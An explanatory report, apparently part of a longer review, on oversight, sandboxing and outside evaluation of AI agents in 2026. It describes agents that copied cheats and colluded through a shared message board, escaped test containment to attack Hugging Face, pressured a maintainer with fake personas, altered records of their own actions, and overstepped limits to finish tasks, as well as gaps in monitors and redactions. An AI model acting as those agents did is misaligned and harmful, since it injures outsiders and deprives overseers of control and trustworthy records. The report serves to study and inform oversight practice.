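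If two GPT-4.1 agents acted independently and each cheated 9% of the time, both would cheat in about 0.8% of cases. If the second agent sees that the first one's cheating was accepted, both would cheat in 7.7% of cases, almost ten times as often. A company that estimated this risk by testing agents one at a time would greatly underestimate it.

These agents were solving a problem, which is a different job from overseeing. Vaid included an AI reviewer in one experiment, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, so a model that copies a cheat in one role may reject it in another. This is decent evidence that an overseer doesn't always share the faults of the system it watches. But the cheats were visible in the code, the reviewer had nothing to gain from them, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored even better on this measure.

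Catching cheats also didn't reliably prevent more cheating. After seeing a cheat that the reviewer had almost always rejected, 59 of the 172 workers cheated anyway. In a separate experiment, a warning from an honest teammate worked much better when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted (20% of agents cheated) than when it showed acceptance (82%).

The results may not apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on Luna, and that total counts each agent once per round it worked. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The study shows that AI systems can lose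 their independence by reading each other's work, but it doesn't measure how often overseers would do so.

### What would make an AI overseer trustworthy

Researchers would first have to agree on what they mean by trust. They might trust an overseer because it is too weak to sabotage anything, because it is aligned, or because it has no goals. Testing its abilities could help show that it is too weak, but would provide little evidence about whether it is aligned or has goals.

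They would also need to agree on how many failures are acceptable. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their X-ray images. If an overseer caught every one of 300 randomly chosen flaws, researchers could be 95% confident that it missed no more than about 1% of flaws like those. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it would have to catch every one of about 3,000. If several overseers work together, researchers also need to measure how often all of them miss the same flaw, which can't be calculated from their separate scores.

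The results apply only to flaws like those the testers planted, which is an important limit because a capable model might produce flaws that no tester thought of. Pistillo and colleagues also acknowledge that such tests probably overstate real detection rates, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

Reading random transcripts that no monitor flagged would avoid some of these problems, but it is slow. If one unflagged transcript in 10,000 contained something serious, people reading 50 a week would find one about every four years on average. Researchers would therefore have to decide how much to rely on planted flaws and how many unflagged transcripts people should still read.

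Testing an AI overseer with planted flaws also works only where there is a right answer. Companies increasingly want AI to judge research as well as code, but the TASTE study suggested that experts often disagree about which of two safety proposals is better. Researchers would need to agree more often on what good judgement looks like before they could say that an AI overseer judged such work reliably.

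## Whether isolated test environments hold

Every kind of monitor misses something, so developers also try to limit what an AI agent can do before anyone notices a problem, usually with a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the example of editing a PowerPoint, where the agent decides what to change and the sandbox, a virtual computer, runs the code.

A sandbox should keep an agent away from outsiders' computers and the developer's systems. In most tests it should also keep agents away from each other, partly because a test can't measure what each agent can do alone if one can pass answers to another.

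Sandboxes are popular because they don't depend on knowing what a model is trying to do. A sandbox that holds will contain an agent whether it is misaligned, confused or hijacked by a criminal. Most respondents to the 2023 survey supported containment, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus lists sandboxing and secure testing infrastructure among its research priorities.

Tests for dangerous abilities depend on sandboxes more than most other work does. To measure how well a model can hack, testers switch off the filters that would normally block hacking, so the sandbox has to contain the model without them.

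### Where agreement ends

Experts who agree on using a sandbox can still disagree about almost every part of its design, starting with internet access. Without internet access, an agent can't download the software it needs. OpenAI blocked direct access in many tests but let agents install software through a shared internal service, which could reach the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI says these controls "balanced security and utility" based on the company's understanding of the threat at the time.

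UK AISI gave agents open internet access in its hacking tests because a human attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

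UK AISI's sandbox allowed all of this, so no agent broke out of it. UK AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, which it used to grant by default. It also admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Credentials raise a similar problem. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for its software service. The agents first used it to leave each other notes, which required no hacking. The Singapore contributors' rule that an agent should have only the access it needs would be a reason to avoid a shared login, but people who accept the rule can still disagree about what access an agent needs.

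Strict isolation is also more practical for some jobs than others. For a test, developers can often install the necessary software in advance and cut the connection. But an agent that works on a company's live code needs access to that code, so a sandbox that kept it away from everything important would make it useless. Showing that a sandbox holds during tests is therefore only weak evidence that sandboxes can contain agents doing real work.

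Since July there has been more agreement that isolation is not enough without monitoring. UK AISI found its problem through general security monitoring, up to three days after the behaviour began, and is now introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. OpenAI concluded that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

### What happened at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but some found a way to communicate through a shared software service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July.

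OpenAI had seen warning signs. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and late that month an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity, along with unauthorized internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents had a new board running the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

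Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a day after another security alert, and announced it on 21 July.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. (Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.)

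Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would check their methods. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include such a check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

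OpenAI described the motive a little differently, saying that a primary one was to search for solutions online. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because keeping the answers out of reach might stop an agent that wants to steal them, but these agents already had answers and continued for days.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. Many joined anyway because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. A few refused, and at least one called the attack "clearly unethical".

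About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, but its filters against hacking were switched off for these agents.

### What they could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They wrote that they had noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. But the agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also left out the following week, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

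The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied. The broad figures are probably sound, since the investigators could trace over 95% of relevant messages to agents in the data, but the accounts of individual agents' motives are less certain.

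In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI says in its technical report that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless the two refer to different logs.

A reader commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR had called for broader investigations that would trace the causes in training and assess the developer's fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledged these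 could take weeks or months.

The investigators did not assess the sandbox, so their report can't show whether it was unusually weak or about as good as other companies'. This is the most important gap for the question of whether sandboxes hold. OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped check its understanding of the incident.

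### Three readings of the same event

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, treats the attack as an ordinary failure to take precautions. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins was also sceptical of OpenAI's account, calling its disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

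OpenAI says in its defence that the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in outside software. This explains why the sandbox failed, but it is a weaker excuse for OpenAI's response, because by 27 June staff knew that agents were communicating and getting past network limits, whatever flaws they were using.

Others see the Hugging Face attack mainly as a sign of misalignment. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, speaking personally and not for METR, called it "a major warning shot". OpenAI used the same phrase and found that some of the behaviour had increased during training, which had rewarded agents for cheating and probing their surroundings. The incident at UK AISI supports this reading, since most of the unauthorised actions there came from another company's model and the sandbox didn't fail.

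OpenAI had told these agents to hack something, with safeguards off, and had given many of them impossible tasks. In later tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold. But the original instructions had allowed only one specific way of solving each task, so the agents were not simply following orders when they attacked those systems.

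The event could also show that containment can't be the main safeguard. If hundreds of agents can search for weaknesses for days and share what they find, a developer would have to close almost every gap, because the agents need to find only a few. This is a good argument against relying on a sandbox like OpenAI's. It is weaker against much stricter isolation, because a test computer with no connection to anything could not have reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's response included much more isolation, which suggests that it still expects containment to be an important safeguard.

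The three readings are compatible. A stricter sandbox, better-behaved agents or a decision to stop the run in June might each have prevented the attack. People disagree about which of these a developer should have been able to rely on, and so about what to fix first.

### The monitor that wasn't running

OpenAI's system for monitoring chains of thought already covered many of the company's main training runs and most of its internal coding, but not these tests. OpenAI says that if the system it had in late August had been running in July, it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

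This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were very interested in altering the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. That makes July close to the best case for this kind of monitor. As Davies and Bearman point out, the safeguard works only while a model's reasoning can be monitored, and OpenAI's next model, Astra, was harder to monitor.

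During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor that detects a case its developers have already studied may not do as well on a new one.

An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI's staff received one, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. They might have responded the same way to an earlier warning in July.

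OpenAI later made a stronger claim in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Some of those safeguards would have flagged the hacking test as unsafe, so testers who want to measure a model's full abilities have to turn them off and need other safeguards that still work without them.

A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses sandboxes and monitors its models' reasoning, even if it leaves the monitor off in some of its riskiest tests. Anyone citing such a statement as evidence of good practice should ask which models and activities are monitored, and who has to stop the work when the monitor detects a problem.

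### What OpenAI changed before releasing Astra

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. It announced these changes before releasing Astra on 3 September:

| | Before the incident | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access in high-risk work | Often blocked, but reachable through a shared service | No direct or indirect access, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored pages |
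| Isolation | Separate containers with network controls | Virtual machines with two independent layers of network limits |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Not running on these tests | Required in all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Response to the most severe alerts | Staff could let the run continue | Staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

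OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an agent could have about an hour before anyone has to stop it. That response would have been fast enough in July, when the attack developed over days, but it may be too slow for faster agents. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It introduced an alignment check that models like Astra must pass before staff can use them internally.

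To see whether Astra would repeat the behaviour, OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement on a problem OpenAI already knew about, but it is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in new situations, particularly since Astra often seems to recognise when it is being tested.

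Several of the changes were still in progress when OpenAI described them in late August, and it did not expect monitoring to replace alignment as models become more capable.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state seeks civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its conduct. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

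The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). In its technical report, OpenAI had called the July attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. If the state's count is right, escapes were not rare, although the count alone doesn't show how serious the other escapes were.

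California and OpenAI also differ on how OpenAI discovered its role in the attack. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's published account, its own alert on 19 July led to the discovery, and it then told Hugging Face. In both versions, OpenAI learned of its role only after the attack had ended.

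Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer. In August, it had conceded that the incident should never have happened and that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

Those improvements don't settle whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate in July. To decide that, a court may need to work out how strictly a company must isolate and monitor a dangerous model during tests, and experts have not agreed on a standard.

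## Checking company claims against outside evidence

A court can make OpenAI hand over documents and answer questions. Everyone else has to judge a company's safety claims from what it publishes and what it lets outsiders see. Four steps help:

1. Find the exact wording of the commitment. News stories and press releases simplify, and a single condition in the original can decide whether a company broke its promise.
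2. Find out what the company did, with which model and when. A safeguard may cover a public product but not the riskiest tests, as with OpenAI's monitoring in July.
3. Ask who checked and how much they could see. Someone who has only read the company's own report knows far less than someone who has tested the model and interviewed staff.
4. Ask what the company kept back. It may have redacted evidence, put some subjects out of bounds or had the right to stop publication.

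Reading the company's reply before deciding also helps, since the two sides may agree on what happened but disagree about what the company promised.

### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is probably the broadest outside check so far, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

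Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR then looked for means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges for assessing AI agents' capabilities. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take an expert days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions.

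To assess agents' motives, METR relied mostly on real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish, the work. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

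METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic found several new weaknesses in its monitoring, though METR thought it would have been very hard for the models of the time to defeat that monitoring.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

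The reassuring part of this finding depends on the company investigating, but in June OpenAI's staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board and let the test continue. The finding about motive has held up well, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also overstepped their limits while trying to complete hard tasks.

The finding also goes out of date quickly. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It thought monitoring models' reasoning was likely to work because the best models still had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. But by September, OpenAI was reporting that Astra's reasoning had become much harder to monitor. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

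### What the companies could keep out

None of the four companies could veto the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after they commented. But METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and gave several reasons.

Most importantly, any company could leave without anyone disclosing it, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose six companies had started and the two with the worst results had dropped out. The published report would cover four companies and make the industry look safer than it was. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under these terms a reader couldn't tell.

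Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR noted these changes only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were left out without notice.

METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement calls. It avoided inviting comparisons between them and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Omitting weak claims is good practice, but doing so only when they are unflattering would bias the findings in the companies' favour. METR still stands by its conclusions.

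A reader commenting on the summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right about access, but METR doesn't depend on the companies for income. Its policy is not to take payment from a company for an independent assessment, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, according to its *Updates*. It does accept free use of the models, worth roughly $400,000 in the investigation at OpenAI by Wijk and colleagues.

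### Did OpenAI skip safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex?

In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which calls for safeguards against misalignment at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI may have broken SB 53, the California law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

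OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

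OpenAI's defence was therefore that it didn't need the safeguards, not that it had them. That leaves two questions.

The first question is whether the "high" cyber level alone was enough to trigger the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI may have described its original intention accurately, but its explanation is weak evidence of what the rule always meant, because the company gave it when releasing a model that the explanation exempted from the safeguards.

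If OpenAI's reading is correct, the second question is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it could not definitively measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy. Six months later, OpenAI applied a stricter standard to Astra's cyber abilities, treating Astra as potentially critical because it could not rule the danger out. Under that standard, uncertain test results on long-range autonomy would have been a reason to add safeguards.

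California's attorney general could impose substantial penalties for a violation, but the office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI is about the Hugging Face attack. The Codex complaint should therefore be cited as a disputed allegation, not a proven violation.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company has to choose a safety plan, follow it and be honest about it, and it may change the plan as needed. The dispute shows that even these requirements can be hard to enforce if the company writes a vague plan and then interprets it itself.

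### METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR review its risk reports since 2025, and the results have gone both ways.

In the first of these reports, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) read the report with and without redactions and received further non-public evidence, both written and spoken. Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions as a result. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have been reliable against a developer trying to game the review.

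In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted version, and thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. This supports the claim that Anthropic reported its evidence honestly, which is a weaker claim than that the model is safe.

Two months later METR was much more critical. METR (2026) did not think the section of Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI automating AI research adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of answering them accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

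An unsupported conclusion can still be true, and METR later agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its July models was low. That agreement is more convincing because METR had rejected an earlier argument on the same subject.

Companies sometimes disclose evidence against themselves. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed the gap in safeguards described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that doesn't, so the number of known failures is a poor way to rank companies.

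### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public report in August, Anthropic also said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends partly on whether the pace of progress has doubled.

According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

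If the best estimate was 1.97, the public sentence was technically accurate. But most readers would take "not yet" to mean some distance remained, when Anthropic privately thought it might already have passed the mark. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

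On the same day, METR released a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

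| How METR measured the pace | Compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's combined index of test results | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

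The range is so wide that nobody can be certain Anthropic has passed a factor of two, or say exactly when it did. This imprecision makes a single-number threshold hard to apply.

The estimate doesn't prove that the August sentence was wrong, either. METR's data run into October, and METR measured improvement from all causes, while Anthropic's sentence was about AI's contribution. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have brought it to 1.8. The private version of Anthropic's report is much better evidence that the public wording was misleading.

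The Associated Press (2026) also left out some of the result's limits when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had compared the recent pace with the pace over a period of about a year and a half, and its estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

### Redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

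Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to its rivals. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking how METR reached its conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that its private case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

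Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, and suggested that Congress should demand to see the full version. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the study and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in a securities filing five days after METR's study, but based it on future models.

The number of redactions is not a good measure of openness. The table compares the terms of four of METR's 2026 projects, including October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

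| Project | What METR could see | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four-company pilot, May | Best internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | Redact its own information or leave silently | Some supporting details |
| Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI investigation, August | Transcripts from agreed dates, during six days on site | Redact non-public information | Nothing important beyond what the investigators noted |
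| Jurkovic and colleagues, misalignment review, October | Only Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Redact or veto the review | Nothing |
| METR, AI research study, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had a full veto over the October review but removed nothing from it. It removed a great deal from the November study, which drew on far more secret information. A review may have no redactions simply because its reviewers saw little worth redacting.

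### What Gray Swan's cheating rates show

Some outside checks don't need a company's cooperation. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

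| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the three Google models in the table differ so much from each other that a company's name or safety framework is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves.

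Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. Astra would score 0.8% if it cheated a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24, so the small gap between Astra and Sol may mean nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios, because cheating every time in 15 would produce only 60%, so its problem is clearly not limited to a few unusual tasks.

These results give some support to OpenAI's claim in September that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, although Gray Swan tested a later version. They provide very little evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, because the test measures what a model tends to do, not whether a monitor or sandbox would stop it.

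How often a model cheats doesn't show how well its company's monitor works. If a monitor caught 90% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating, about 6% of its runs would still contain undetected cheating, compared with 0.8% for Astra with no monitor at all. A company with an excellent monitor could therefore have a worse overall result than a company with a well-behaved model and a monitor that doesn't work. To test the safeguard, Gray Swan would need to run the agents under the company's own monitoring and count how much cheating went undetected.

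Counts of cheating can also be too low. UK AISI used an AI model to look for cheating in agents' reasoning and actions, and described the results as lower bounds. NIST, the US government's standards institute, warned that its figures showed what its tool had detected and were not absolute claims about any model. If Gray Swan's method also misses some cheating, it would make models that cheat subtly look better than they are, and those models matter most for control.

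Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes the scores harder to game, but it also means outsiders can't judge whether each scenario is a fair test or whether models recognise it as a test.

### Evaluators with badges and laptops

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that the leading companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. Huamani and Chan reported that Anthropic had committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

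This would mainly help with the second and third steps, finding out what a company did and letting someone check it properly. In three weeks on site, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research found a number of new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which METR announced in October. A permanent on-site evaluator could also see whether staff respond to alerts, which no test of a model can show.

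It would do less about what companies withhold. METR's most heavily redacted study of the year came from its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told Huamani and Chan that independent auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle these measures and make them public. Other critics asked how independent the evaluators could be and who would write their standards.

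Giving evaluators more access also makes them a more attractive target for attackers. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an organisation that holds secrets from several AI companies will need security strong enough to protect them.

### Outside auditors by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

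An auditor could establish whether a company follows its own rules, which would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But it takes technical tests to find out whether those rules would contain a misaligned model. The companies will presumably pay the auditors they hire, whereas METR avoids taking payment for its assessments. The audits will be much more useful if a company can't quietly dismiss an auditor, and if the auditor can at least publish its conclusions and a description of what it wasn't allowed to discuss.

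The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so a company may have to choose its auditor before it knows what standards its controls must meet.
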